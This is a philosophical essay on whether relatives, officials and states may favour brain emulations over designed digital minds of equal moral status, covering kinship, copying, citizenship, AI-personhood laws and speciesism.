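People often treat genes as the basis of kinship. Ada has no cells and therefore no genes, except perhaps as data in a file, so any biological tie to her daughter has to run through the schoolteacher. Biological parenthood also takes more than one form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* explains that a child can have two genetic parents and a third, gestational parent who carried the pregnancy. None of the three has to be a social parent, someone who raises the child and whom others regard as responsible for it.

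In *Family History*, Velleman (2005) argues that biological ties matter because relatives help people understand themselves. In a parent or sibling, people can see from the outside a manner or way of thinking that they share but could not describe. This is hard to see on their own, because introspection is a poor guide to temperament and people tend to pose in front of mirrors. Relatives' lives also show what someone with a similar nature can make of herself. Velleman therefore objects to conceiving children with sperm or eggs from anonymous donors, which deliberately cuts the children off from at least one biological parent. He does not object to adoption, because adoptive parents volunteer to care for a child who has already lost that tie.

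An emulation could provide much of what Velleman values. Suppose a woman's biological father was an anonymous sperm donor who has died, but someone has made an emulation of him. She could learn about herself from the emulation's humour, temper and habits of thought, even if it were strictly a new person. This gives her a reason to want this emulation to survive that she does not have for others. But benefiting from the self-knowledge does not mean that she owes the emulation anything in return. She might also get most of what she needs from a few long conversations.

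Haslanger (2009), in *Family, Ancestry and Self*, replies to Velleman as a philosopher and an adoptive mother. She points out that people also learn what they are like from friends, adoptive relatives and fictional characters. They also notice resemblances selectively. A friend told Haslanger, who is white, that her adopted Black son looked a lot like her, and that others missed it because they were looking at skin colour. *Our Sense of Self* (2019) raises a related doubt about the accuracy of a self-image drawn from family history. Velleman admits that he is speculating when he traces his restlessness to great-grandparents who left Ukraine.

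The evidence on adoption gives Haslanger some support. She cites research which found that adult adoptees lived in many ways much as other people do. Most of the differences, such as lower self-esteem, were associated with adoptees who had searched for their birth relatives, although it is unclear whether searching was a cause or an effect. Even after a good reunion with a birth mother, an adoptee's main relationship was usually still with the adoptive mother. Haslanger accepts that contact with biological relatives can be valuable, but thinks this is largely because society treats the biological family as the norm. She compares such contact to Adam Smith's linen shirt, which an eighteenth-century labourer needed to appear respectable in public but a Roman did not.

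Velleman and Haslanger disagree about less than they appear to. Velleman told Haslanger that his argument concerns people deciding whether to create a child and does not apply to ordinary adoption. It does not imply that an absent biological parent has a stronger claim on a child's loyalty than the parents who raised her.

Some philosophers do think biology can create a duty by itself, or at least help to create one. Jeff McMahan imagines a sperm donor who has no part in his biological child's life but could save the child by donating bone marrow. Many people feel he should donate it. *The Ties that Undermine* argues against explaining such cases by the biological tie. Even if McMahan is right, the donor's duty is to a child he helped bring into existence. The woman in the earlier example did not help bring her biological father or his emulation into existence, so the case does not show that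 she owes him anything.

Humanum Review's *The Rights of Children* defends a stronger view, that the genetic connection alone makes a parent's love irreplaceable. This would be an awkward basis for favouring emulations, because the more kinship depends on the body and its genes, the less certain it is that a mind on a server can be family. Rulli's *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child* examines eight reasons for wanting a genetically related child, including resemblance, love and a kind of immortality. She finds nearly all of them too weak to defeat a duty to adopt, if there is one.

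Shared history and care explain the test cases better. Kolodny has applied his theory of resonance to parents and children. As Brewer-Davis describes his view, society as a whole is responsible for its children, and a parent's history with a particular child adds to the parent's share of that responsibility. What the child later owes depends on how willingly and how well the parent met that responsibility. Brewer-Davis objects that someone might do more for society's children by abandoning her own child and caring for another. She thinks the profound influence parents and children have on each other explains the parental tie better. Both accounts give adoptive parents a full claim on a child they raised and an unknown biological parent very little claim.

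A social role might also be enough for kinship. Fenton (2017), in *Who counts as a parent for the purposes of filial obligations?*, argues that anyone who fills the role of a parent is a parent, whatever the biology. Even if Ada is a new person, she could then become the daughter's parent by acting as one. Brewer-Davis is more doubtful about roles. Some sisters are close and others are not, so she treats the label "sister" as a rough guide to the actual relationship.

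The same reasoning applies to designed minds. If a designed mind had raised the daughter from infancy, she would owe it much of what other people owe their parents, whether or not designed minds in general are humanity's children. If Bel were that mind, kinship would give the daughter a reason to save Bel.

### A thousand Adas

Suppose the company that runs Ada's server starts 1,000 copies of her from the original scan, all at the same moment. Each remembers bringing up the daughter and expects to see her on Sunday. They cannot all be identical to the schoolteacher, because they are distinct from one another.

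Closest-continuer theorists have particular trouble with this case. Ada may be the schoolteacher if she is the only copy running, but if there are 1,000 equally good candidates, none is closest. The schoolteacher has then presumably ceased to exist, even though nobody has harmed any of the copies. Chalmers observes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on facts outside the person. Parfit's position avoids this difficulty because what matters in survival can hold between the schoolteacher and every copy. But Chalmers notes that this raises uncomfortable questions about whether each copy has the same rights.

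Each copy has full moral status, because each is a separate mind with a future to lose. Torturing one would be as wrong as torturing Bel. The difficulty concerns only what the daughter owes the copies as family.

She can't treat each copy as she would have treated her mother. Visiting each one for ten minutes a week would take 10,000 of the week's 10,080 minutes, leaving 80 for sleep and everything else.

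Claims based on life before the copying seem to belong to the copies jointly. If the schoolteacher had lent her daughter £1,000, the daughter would now owe £1,000 in total, not £1,000 to each copy. Gratitude is less exact than a debt, but it is also owed for something that happened once. Kolodny compares a traveller who gets help from many people along the road with one who gets the same help from a single companion. The first can repay each helper and move on, while the second owes the companion a lasting, open-ended concern. If that companion later became 1,000 people, the traveller would have 1,000 people to thank but would still have received the help only once.

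Fenton argues that a child can have more than two parents, and therefore filial obligations to more than two people. A child raised by four adults receives care from all four, but Ada's daughter had one upbringing from one mother, and copying Ada afterwards did not add to it. Fenton's argument therefore does not seem to support a full claim for every copy.

Whether the claims are joint makes a large difference in a rescue. Suppose the daughter gives her mother a weight of 3, including an extra 2 for kinship. If each of the 1,000 copies has the full weight, together they count as 3,000, and the daughter could save them instead of 2,999 designed minds, at a net loss of 1,999 lives. If the copies share the extra 2, they count as 1,002, and she could save them instead of at most 1,001 designed minds, at a net loss of one life.

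Sharing the extra weight among the copies also fits what the daughter stands to lose. If one copy is in danger and 999 are safe, its destruction would be terrible for that copy, but it would not deprive her of her mother in the way that losing the only copy would. If the other 999 had already gone, the last one would have all the extra weight. Some may dislike this result, as they dislike closest-continuer theories, because it makes a copy's claim on the daughter depend on how many others are still running. But if the copies did not share the weight, anyone with access to the scan could multiply her duties at will.

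Copies need not share claims based on their lives since the copying. One copy might move in with the daughter and help to bring up her children for ten years, while another takes a job abroad and never calls. The first has earned her own claim, and the existence of other copies does not weaken it. A copy that the company resets to the original scan every night could earn very little. Brewer-Davis thinks that visits to someone who never remembers the visitor from one time to the next cannot build an extended relationship. The nightly reset would have the same effect, though each day's copy could still suffer and would need decent treatment.

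The daughter did not agree to the copying, but a child does not agree to have a younger brother either, and she still comes to owe him something. The parents who had him owe him more, though philosophers dispute even some of their duties. *How Do We Acquire Parental Responsibilities?* (2008) starts from accidental fathers, who had a child despite taking every precaution expected of them. Unlike an accidental father, the daughter did nothing that led to the copies, so the company that started them should be the first to pay for keeping them running. She may come to owe more to particular copies as she gets to know them, but the company cannot create that history for her just by starting them.

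### How far kinship reaches

Like the daughter, the schoolteacher's husband and grandchildren might have family reasons to save Ada, depending on what they have shared with the schoolteacher and on whether Ada counts as the same person. It is harder to extend such reasons to people who have never met her.

Genetic relatedness seems to offer a way, because it links distant relatives who know nothing of each other. It is the expected share of genes that two people inherited from the same recent ancestors. Each shared ancestor contributes 1/2 raised to the number of parent-child links that connect the two people through that ancestor, and their relatedness is the sum of these contributions. Full siblings share two parents, with two links through each, so their relatedness is 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. First cousins share two grandparents, with four links through each, so theirs is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. Each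 further degree of cousin divides the figure by four, which gives 1/32 for second cousins, 1/128 for third cousins and about one in two million for tenth cousins.

Suppose the extra weight people may give their relatives is proportional to relatedness, and a mother has a weight of 10. Ada has no genes of her own, so suppose also that she counts as being as closely related to each member of the schoolteacher's family as the schoolteacher is.

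| Relation to the schoolteacher | Relatedness | Partiality weight |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 1/2 | 10 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 3.25 |
| Second cousin | 1/32 | 1.56 |
| Third cousin | 1/128 | 1.14 |
| Tenth cousin | 1/2,097,152 | 1.000009 |

Even the last of these weights is above 1, so a tenth cousin who took the arithmetic literally would save Ada over Bel if all else were exactly equal. But almost any other difference between the two would matter more, so a weight this small can't justify a general priority. For example, if Ada's server had a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving and Bel's was certain to survive, the cousin would have no justification for choosing Ada.

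Relatedness is also a poor measure of what relatives owe each other. It is 1 for identical twins and 1/2 for a mother and daughter, yet hardly anyone thinks a woman owes her twin twice as much as her child. It is close to zero for most married couples and for most adoptive parents and their children. Adoption suggests that obligations between relatives depend on shared history and care instead, and a tenth cousin shares neither with Ada.

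Family ties also cannot extend to strangers through a chain of other people. A neighbour may be close to the daughter, and the daughter to Ada, without the neighbour being close to Ada. The neighbour has a reason to consider how badly the daughter would grieve, but that reason is impartial and applies equally to the grief of someone who has worked beside Bel for twenty years.

A family's reasons for favouring an emulated relative can also lapse. A server might run Ada for 300 years, long after her daughter and grandchildren have died. Some later descendants might visit her, come to love her and put her first, as her daughter did. If none did, Ada would be as alone as a newly trained designed mind, and a human at the switch would need some tie to her other than family to justify saving her before Bel.

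## Compatriots, and whom a state may favour

Citizenship ties together people who will never meet. Governments run pensions and hospitals mainly for their own citizens, even when foreigners are poorer and would gain more. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that anyone defending a privileged position for humans could model it on this practice. A stranger would then need no family connection to Ada to justify favouring her, because the state could put emulations first as it does its own citizens.

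Whether the model works depends on why states may favour their citizens. In *The justification of national partiality*, Hurka (1997) asks whether national partiality is more like partiality towards family, which common sense treats as a duty, or partiality towards one's own race, which most people condemn. A preference for human-derived minds could resemble either.

Comparing three minds with equal moral status helps test the possible justifications. Ada is a copy of a schoolteacher who was a citizen and taught in the country for forty years. Carlo is a copy of an Italian engineer who never visited the country. A local company bought the scan of the engineer's brain and started running Carlo last week. Bel is a designed mind who has worked in the country's hospitals for twenty years.

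### Cooperation

Citizens pay taxes, obey the same laws and maintain the courts, roads and defences they all use. A common argument is that they therefore owe each other a fair share of what they produce together. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, calls a society based on this idea a mutual-benefit society, and argues that real states do not work this way. They deny resident foreigners many of the benefits of citizenship, even though these residents often contribute more than they receive. Some citizens are born with disabilities so severe that they will never be net contributors, but states still treat them as full members, and most people think this is right.

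A defender of the argument could reply that borders are a cheap but imperfect way to pick out people who cooperate. Goodin accepts that a perfect method might cost too much. But it would be easy to admit guest workers who have done useful jobs for years, and many states don't.

If cooperation is what matters, Bel has a strong claim and Carlo has almost none. Ada's claim depends on whether the schoolteacher's forty years of work count as hers. They do if she is the schoolteacher, but if she is a new person, she has contributed only the work she has done since she was started. On the strictest version of the argument, nobody may take out more than she puts in, so an emulation who used more electricity than she could pay for would be cut off. Anyone who rejects cutting off disabled citizens on these grounds should reject it for emulations too.

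Another version starts from the fact that people have to obey the state. Security and other public goods exist only because the state makes nearly everyone cooperate, so everyone it compels should have a say in how it provides them. People also need a decent share of resources to make use of it. This version would cover any mind that lives under the state's laws for more than a short visit. Carlo would qualify within a few years, and Bel would have qualified long ago.

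### National identity

In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller bases special obligations to compatriots on a shared identity. He describes a nation as a group whose members believe they belong together and accept commitments to one another. It also has a long history, acts collectively, and has a homeland and a distinct public culture. Miller thinks belonging to such a community is valuable in itself and supports the trust on which democracy and the welfare state depend.

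Common ancestry can be part of national identity but isn't essential to it. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, lists ethnic origin among the ties that may bind a nation, along with territory, language, religion, political institutions and culture, and says that no single one is necessary. The nineteenth-century French historian Ernest Renan went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he set aside race, language and religion, and thought a nation needed only a rich legacy of shared memories and a present desire to live together.

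Ada would probably share the national identity, since she remembers growing up in the country and talks like its people. Carlo's national identity is Italian. Bel might have absorbed the public culture in twenty years on hospital wards, but under Miller's account it also matters whether other members accept her as one of them. This is a weakness in the account, because if most citizens believed that no designed mind could belong to their nation, their refusal to accept Bel would help to make it true. Miller responds to the similar problem about immigrants by arguing that public debate can change a national identity, and that people of any ethnic origin can come to share it. This would help Bel only after the debate had led citizens to accept her.

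Miller (2005) also requires states to be strictly impartial about basic rights, so a state may not violate a foreigner's rights even to obtain large benefits for its citizens. It has more freedom to favour its citizens when it gives aid. *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice* rejects the whole approach, arguing that neither the useful effects of national attachments nor their intrinsic value can justify special duties of distributive justice within a nation.

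### Shared history

Hurka answers the question about families and races by arguing that partiality is appropriate between people who have a history of doing good together. A married couple have such a history because they have supported each other for years. Citizens have one too. His example is the public health system that Canadians set up and maintained. Fellow citizens interact much less closely than a couple do, but they produce far greater benefits together. National partiality therefore has something in common with family partiality. People who merely share a race may not have done anything together.

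Bel, after twenty years in hospitals, has taken part in the kind of achievement Hurka has in mind. The schoolteacher helped to educate the country's children, and Ada shares that history if the schoolteacher's past belongs to her. Carlo has no part in that history yet.

This justification seems to leave out people whom every decent state protects. A newborn has no history of doing good with anyone, and neither does an immigrant who has just become a citizen. Shared history may explain why people feel loyal to their compatriots, but it can't be the only reason for the state to look after its citizens.

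### States as assigned protectors

Goodin thinks that duties to compatriots are general duties that people have divided up. If someone is drowning off a crowded beach, all the bathers have a duty to see that she is saved, but if hundreds swim out together, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. Appointing a lifeguard solves the problem, and the lifeguard's special responsibility comes from that appointment, not from any bond with the swimmer. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for a similar reason. In Goodin's view, states divide up responsibility in the same way, and citizenship records which state is responsible for whom.

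The arrangement is fair only if everyone has a competent protector. If a clerical error leaves a patient off every doctor's list, the whole staff becomes responsible for her. Refugees and stateless people are likewise the responsibility of all states together. No particular state has to take them in, but Goodin thinks it is wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at their expense. He concludes that putting compatriots first is often, and perhaps usually, wrong, because the present system serves so many people badly.

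Ada has a protector if her state treats her as the same citizen as the schoolteacher, and Carlo has one if Italy does the same for him. Bel may have none, because no state has made her a citizen despite her twenty years of work. On Goodin's account, this is a reason for the state not to press Ada's claim too strongly against Bel's, though someone who thinks of citizenship as a club would see it as a reason to put Bel last.

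Goodin also points out that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than citizens. Under the international law he describes, a state may conscript its citizens and tax them while they live abroad, but it may not do these things to foreigners. It may let a factory's fumes damage its own people's property, but not let them drift over the border. US law capped a nuclear reactor operator's liability for an accident at $560 million, but if a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, international law would not have held Canadian claimants to that cap. Fellow citizens have stronger claims to help but must bear more burdens, while the main duty to outsiders is not to harm them. So a state that took over Bel's private server to run Ada could not defend itself by pointing out that Bel was not a citizen.

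| Ground | Ada | Carlo | Bel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Yes, if the schoolteacher's work counts as hers | Not yet | Yes |
| National identity | Probably | Not yet | Yes, if she shares the culture and others accept her |
| Shared history | Yes, if the schoolteacher's past is hers | Not yet | Yes |
| Assigned responsibility | Yes, if the state keeps her as a citizen | Italy's, if it accepts him | All states', until one accepts her |

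Three of the grounds depend on what a mind has done or come to share, and they favour Bel over Carlo. The fourth depends on which state is responsible for her. None of the four favours Carlo for being a copy of a human brain, so favouring compatriots cannot justify favouring emulations as a class. Shulman and Bostrom similarly observe that people may have closer social ties to AI systems that work as their administrators, advisers and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

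### Citizenship by descent

Origin matters more in the rules for citizenship. Most people become citizens at birth, either because of where they are born or because a parent is a citizen. Lawyers call the second rule *jus sanguinis*, the right of blood. This rule looks like a precedent for favouring emulations, since a baby who has done nothing for a country can be a citizen because of her parents.

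The existing rules on citizenship by descent would not fit Ada easily, because nobody gave birth to her. A legislature could extend them to treat anyone copied from a citizen as a citizen. Ada would then qualify, but Carlo would not, because he is copied from an Italian. Citizenship by descent excludes most of humanity, and it would put Ada ahead of Carlo for the same reason that it would put her ahead of Bel. It is therefore a poor model for a rule that favours all emulations.

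States also limit citizenship by descent when descendants have no other ties to the country. For many years Italy recognised the descendants of emigrants as citizens without any generational limit, provided that nobody in the line had lost citizenship before passing it on. In 2025 it restricted automatic recognition, in most cases, to people with an Italian parent or grandparent. The legislature no longer considered a connection through a great-great-grandfather enough, even though it was genuine.

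In *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar criticises allocating citizenship by birth. She compares it to the old English entail, which kept landed estates in the same family for generations. Citizenship of a rich country is worth a great deal in income, safety and education, and those who inherit it have done nothing to earn it. Her criticism applies even to descent rules much milder than those people have used to enslave and disenfranchise others. It also applies to citizenship by place of birth, since nobody chooses where they are born.

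Shachar would keep inherited citizenship but have rich countries pay a levy on the advantage it brings, and use the money to improve the lives of people born elsewhere. She would also let people become citizens through *jus nexi*, a right based on their real connection to a society. Bel would qualify after twenty years in the hospitals, and Carlo might later.

One defence of birth rules is that they give each child a protector from the first day, before she can form any connection of her own. This is a good reason to give citizenship to newborns and perhaps to newly started emulations, but it is no reason to refuse it to Bel. Newly started designed minds need a protector just as much. A rule based on where a mind is first started would give them one, but it would let companies choose a mind's nationality by choosing a data centre. A state might do better to make whoever starts a mind register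 it and pay for its support until it has a livelihood.

### The official at the switch

Premise 4 can fail even for Ada's son, if he is the official who controls the emergency electricity supply. His sister could use her own generator to save Ada. He has as much reason to love Ada as his sister does, but he may not allocate the public supply on that basis.

He controls the supply on the public's behalf, for certain purposes that do not include saving his relatives. Bel also has no choice about who controls the switch, and her life depends on his decision. If he tells her that the rules favour the server with the better chance of recovery, she can at least check whether he is applying them fairly, but if he tells her that Ada is his mother, his reason has nothing to do with his job. The public could not avoid the problem by accepting such favours as a perk of office, because minds with relatives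 in government would then have a permanent advantage.

Some public roles do require taking sides. A defence lawyer should do her best for her client, and Goodin cites the view that this is right only if everyone has a lawyer. The official is more like a judge, because he has to decide between the parties. In the United States, a federal judge must withdraw from a case if a close relative is a party to it, and a court might have to decide whether Ada counts as a relative. But a judge must also withdraw whenever someone could reasonably question his impartiality, and that rule would apply to the son even if no court had ruled on whether Ada is his mother.

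If there is no time to find a replacement, the son should follow whatever rule the public has set for emergencies, or toss a coin if there is none. Most people would forgive a lifeguard who swam to her own mother before a stranger, and they might also forgive the son for choosing Ada. But that would not mean he was entitled to choose her, and a government could not make his excuse into a policy.

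Requiring officials to be neutral doesn't settle whom the rules should favour. A legislature might tell officials to save citizens before foreigners. Even then, *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that nationality may matter only for certain goods. Ambulance crews, for example, treat people without checking their nationality. A state can reasonably pay Ada a pension that it does not pay Carlo, since citizens have built up the pension scheme over time, but it is harder to see why her pension rights should give her the last of the electricity.

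### Equal status without equal legal protection

A legislature might grant that Ada and Bel matter equally but still give legal protection only to Ada. This can be consistent, because a law needs more than a sound moral claim to justify it. Cheating on a spouse is wrong, but a law that forced people to be faithful would be an abuse of power. Basl and Schouten (2018), in *Can We Use Social Policy to Enhance Compliance with Moral Obligations to Animals?*, apply this distinction to factory farming and animal experiments. Campaigners often argue that the state should ban these practices because they are incompatible with animals' moral status. Basl and Schouten reply that this argument, if sound, gives people reason to stop using animals in these ways, but that supporters of a ban must also show that the state may legitimately force those who disagree to stop.

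Basl and Schouten consider two ways to do so. Citizens may authorise the ban through a democratic process, or the ban may be necessary to protect a *political interest*, which is an interest the state must protect if citizens are to form their own conception of the good (their view of what makes a life worth living). This draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought of citizens as people able to form and revise such a conception and take responsibility for how they pursue it. Basl and Schouten hold that animals can't do this and so have no political interests of their own. Animal experiments also don't prevent citizens who oppose them from living by their own values. If most of the public accepts the experiments, the state may permit them, even if the animals have the same moral status as humans.

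Someone who favours emulations could try the same argument, saying that voters have authorised legal protection for Ada but not for Bel, and that the state may therefore leave Bel unprotected without denying her equal worth.

The argument fails for Bel because she lacks the features that keep laboratory animals outside the class of citizens. By assumption she has the same capacities as Ada, so she can decide what she wants from life, change her mind about it and answer for what she does. She therefore has political interests, and on Basl and Schouten's account the state may use its power to protect them without waiting for a majority to agree. She can't plan a life if her owner may delete her whenever he likes. The state also makes her obey its laws, so it owes her a justification for them.

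These capacities would entitle Bel to basic protection wherever she is, but they would not make her a member of every state. A tourist can form a conception of the good too, and her hosts must protect her from murder, but they need not give her a vote or a pension. Bel's claims to a vote and to public money depend more on her twenty years in the country.

Some designed minds might be able to suffer but not to plan a life. They would be in the same position as animals, and so would an emulation severely damaged by scanning. A supporter of Basl and Schouten's approach who wants to protect all humans could give three arguments. A majority may favour doing so. It can also be safer to assume that a human has the relevant capacities than to risk a mistake. And every human is related to some citizens, whose political interests may be impossible to protect without protecting her. The argument from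 relatives would apply to the damaged emulation if her family were still alive, but most designed minds would have no family. Human origin is therefore a real advantage, but only for beings who lack the capacities of citizens. It gives the state no reason to rank Ada above Bel, who has those capacities.

The approach is controversial even for animals. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, for example, argue that domesticated animals should count as citizens because they live and participate in human society. If they are right, equal moral status and legal protection are harder to separate than Basl and Schouten suppose, and Bel's case becomes stronger.

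### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have decided that AI systems cannot be legal persons. *Legal personhood* is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or to sue. Companies have it, so it is not the same as moral status or citizenship.

In 2022 Idaho passed a one-sentence provision that forbids granting personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law prevents government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in a list of things that includes artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. In 2025 North Dakota changed its general definition of a person to exclude artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would declare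 AI systems nonsentient for all purposes under state law and stop them from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

None of these laws mentions emulations. The Ohio bill comes closest to covering them, because it defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produces its outputs by computation. Ada's lawyer could argue that an emulation reproduces a person's thinking and does not merely simulate it, a distinction Sandberg and Bostrom drew. But Ada is software that learns and solves problems as humans do, and a judge who gave the definition its ordinary meaning would probably apply it to her.

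The other laws are less clear. In Idaho, Ada's lawyer could say that her intelligence is human and only the hardware is artificial. The state could answer that anything running on a server is artificial, or that the server is an inanimate object. Utah's list ends with any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being, which is a strange category because biologists put humans in the same domain as plants and mushrooms. Ada belongs to no taxonomic domain unless she counts as human.

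These laws would probably exclude both Ada and Bel, because they classify minds by what they run on rather than whom they copy. They are therefore no precedent for favouring emulations. A legislature that wanted to protect only Ada would have to add an exception for minds of human origin. Lawmakers may have practical reasons to deny personhood to today's systems. The Ohio bill, for example, would hold humans responsible for harm that AI systems cause. But if Ada and Bel are as the example describes them, a declaration that they cannot feel would be false.

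### Dividing computing power

Laws about public resources usually affect many minds at once, and the same partiality weight can then have very different effects. Suppose a state has 12 million units of computing power to share among 1 million emulations and 9 million designed minds, all residents with equal needs. Equal shares would give each mind 1.2 units. The legislature instead adopts a weight of 3, so that each emulation gets three times as much as each designed mind. Each emulation then gets 3 units and each designed mind gets 1, for group totals of 3 million and 9 million units.

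To get from weights to these shares, the legislature must also assume something about how a mind's benefit grows as it gets more units. If every unit did the same good however much a mind already had, the legislature would maximise the weighted benefit by giving all 12 million units to the emulations. In practice the first units keep a mind running, and later ones may only speed it up. If the benefit of *x* units grows as the logarithm of *x*, an extra unit for a mind with weight *w* is worth *w/x* to the legislature. The weighted total is greatest when *w/x* is the same for everyone, so a mind with a weight of 3 gets three times as much as a mind with a weight of 1.

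If the populations are reversed, with 9 million emulations and 1 million designed minds, the emulations count as 27 million shares and the designed minds as 1 million. Dividing 12 million units by 28 million shares gives about 0.43 units for each designed mind and 1.29 for each emulation.

| Population | Equal share | Each emulation | Each designed mind | Designed mind's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
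| 1 million emulations, 9 million designed minds | 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 17% |
| 9 million emulations, 1 million designed minds | 1.2 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 64% |

The weight is 3 in both cases, but each designed mind loses nearly four times as much when designed minds are a minority. In general, if *w* is the weight and *p* is the fraction of the population that the state favours, each of the others gets 1/(1 + (*w* − 1)*p*) of an equal share. As *p* approaches 1, this falls towards 1/*w*, which is a third when the weight is 3. Each emulation gets 150 per cent more than an equal share when emulations are rare. When they are the majority, each gets only 7 per cent more, while each designed mind loses almost two-thirds of an equal share.

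It could also be fatal. Suppose a mind needs 1 unit to keep running. In the original population everyone survives, because the designed minds get exactly 1 unit each. After the reversal they get less than half of what they need, although there is enough for everybody. The distributive objection, that partiality adds to the disadvantages of outsiders, is hard to answer here.

A state could avoid the deaths by meeting everyone's basic needs before applying the weight. It would give 1 unit to each of the 10 million minds and divide the remaining 2 million units by weight. With 9 million emulations, each designed mind would get about 1.07 units and each emulation 1.21. With 1 million emulations, the figures would be 1.17 and 1.5. This fits Miller's view that a government has some freedom to favour its own people but must respect everyone's basic rights. The legislature would still need to explain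 why human origin should affect even the surplus, and the grounds for favouring compatriots do not explain this.

Copying makes the rule less stable. If each of the original 1 million emulations copied itself once, there would be 2 million emulations with 6 million shares. Each designed mind would then get 0.8 units, less than it needs, without having done anything to cause the change. Equal shares would also fall, from 1.2 units to about 1.09, so an impartial rule would not remove the problem.

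Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds might multiply so quickly that an equal universal basic income would fall below what a human needs to survive. In an ordinary democracy, a large majority of digital minds could also take control of taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with a world in which humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Such a society would probably require parents to show that they could support their children, or ration permits to have them. If people could copy themselves, it might make them share a single vote with their copies.

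These restrictions would apply to emulations and designed minds alike. The reason for them is how fast a population can grow, which depends on how people make minds rather than on whether a mind copies a human. A state could justify them to Bel because it would impose the same limits on Ada.

### A guaranteed share for existing humans

Humans might need protection of their own if digital minds outnumbered them and gained far more from each unit of resources. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest three minimum shares for existing people, and think the case for them weakens as the shares get larger. The smallest would give everyone access to a fantastically good life. The second would give everyone at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, provided that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. The largest would give existing humanity control of a significant fraction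 of the total, such as 10 per cent, with ownership spread widely.

The last two differ by a factor of about 12,500 per person, if the 10 per cent share is divided equally. A quadrillionth each for 8 billion people comes to 0.0008 per cent of the total.

Shulman and Bostrom justify such guarantees mainly as a compromise. They imagine minds that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. Giving these minds 99.99 per cent of all resources, and humans the rest, would produce almost as much total well-being as giving the minds everything. For humans it might be more than 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because advanced technology would make even a tiny share extremely valuable. People who are unsure which moral view is correct, or who want to avoid conflict, therefore have good reason to accept the compromise. Shulman and Bostrom add that societies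 already protect some minorities whose needs are expensive, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

This argument is about people who already exist when the change comes, so it does not favour human origin in general. A woman alive today might keep her share if she survived as an emulation. If she made 1,000 copies of herself, they would presumably have to divide it. An emulation who was a new person would have no better claim under the guarantee than a designed mind started on the same day.

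Ada's position is unusual because the schoolteacher is dead. Bostrom and Shulman say that past generations should probably receive some consideration, perhaps more than 1 per cent of humanity's share, because it may be possible to benefit the dead, for example by making replicas of them. A fund for past generations might therefore pay for Ada's server without taking anything from Bel, because the money would come out of the share already set aside for humans.

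## Loyalty to the human species

Carlo, the copy of an Italian engineer, has no relatives or compatriots in the country where his server runs. If we assume for now that emulations belong to the human species, he still shares a species with everyone there. A stranger might then put Ada or Carlo before Bel out of loyalty to humanity, much as people put their relatives first out of loyalty to their families.

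Critics call favouring humans over other creatures *speciesism*, a word that Richard Ryder coined and the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in the 1970s. The best-known defence of it is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006), a lecture published after his death. According to a University of Oregon notice about the lecture, Williams accuses his opponents of attempting "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

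### No view from the universe

Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view, so humans have neither a large nor a small amount of importance to the universe. He is rejecting an old belief that they have a definite amount of importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers who praised human dignity thought the amount was large. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched, but also that their wretchedness was a central concern of God's. Mattering very little to the universe is still a way of mattering to it, so Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell held another version of the belief when he dwelt on how small and brief human life is.

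Williams uses this against the complaint that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans matter more than other creatures in absolute terms. He replies that she only has to believe that humans matter more *to us*, which is unsurprising when everyone in the discussion is human. In the formula *w × s × b*, he is defending a high *w*, not a high *s*.

Williams's scepticism fits the defence of priority less well than his conclusion does. Premise 1 gives Ada and Bel an equal status that holds for every chooser, including Martians, while Williams distrusts the idea of a value that binds every possible creature. But someone can accept his view of loyalty and still regard Bel as Ada's equal, because humans could believe in equal worth from their own point of view.

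Critics also complain that a preference with no reason behind it is a prejudice. Williams answers that "it's a human being" is a reason. If rescuers hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they bring all the help they can without first asking how rational or self-aware those people are. Singer would judge the seriousness of killing by whether the individual has capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those capacities are a better reason. If they count because people value them, people value humanity too. If they count because a world with rational beings is simply better, the argument again relies on the idea of a cosmic score.

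In his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger objects that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view either. Someone who thinks Bel's suffering is as bad as Ada's is also judging as a human being. This seems right. If there is no cosmic point of view, neither loyal nor impartial humans are making a mistake about the universe.

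The burning building is also weak evidence that humans should have priority. It shows that hearing there are humans inside is enough to send the rescuers in, but they might have just as much reason to go in for ten designed minds like Bel. A reason to help humans is a reason to help them *first* only if it outweighs the reason to help someone else, and the example doesn't include anyone else who needs help.

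Williams has a further argument against impartiality. Utilitarians often recommend judging from the standpoint of an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Williams thinks that taking on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu reply that he has left out happiness, which the observer would also take into account. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by recalling *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks his brother whether he would build a happy world on the torture of one child. The brother says no, and Grau thinks an observer who truly felt the world's suffering might likewise find little consolation in its pleasures.

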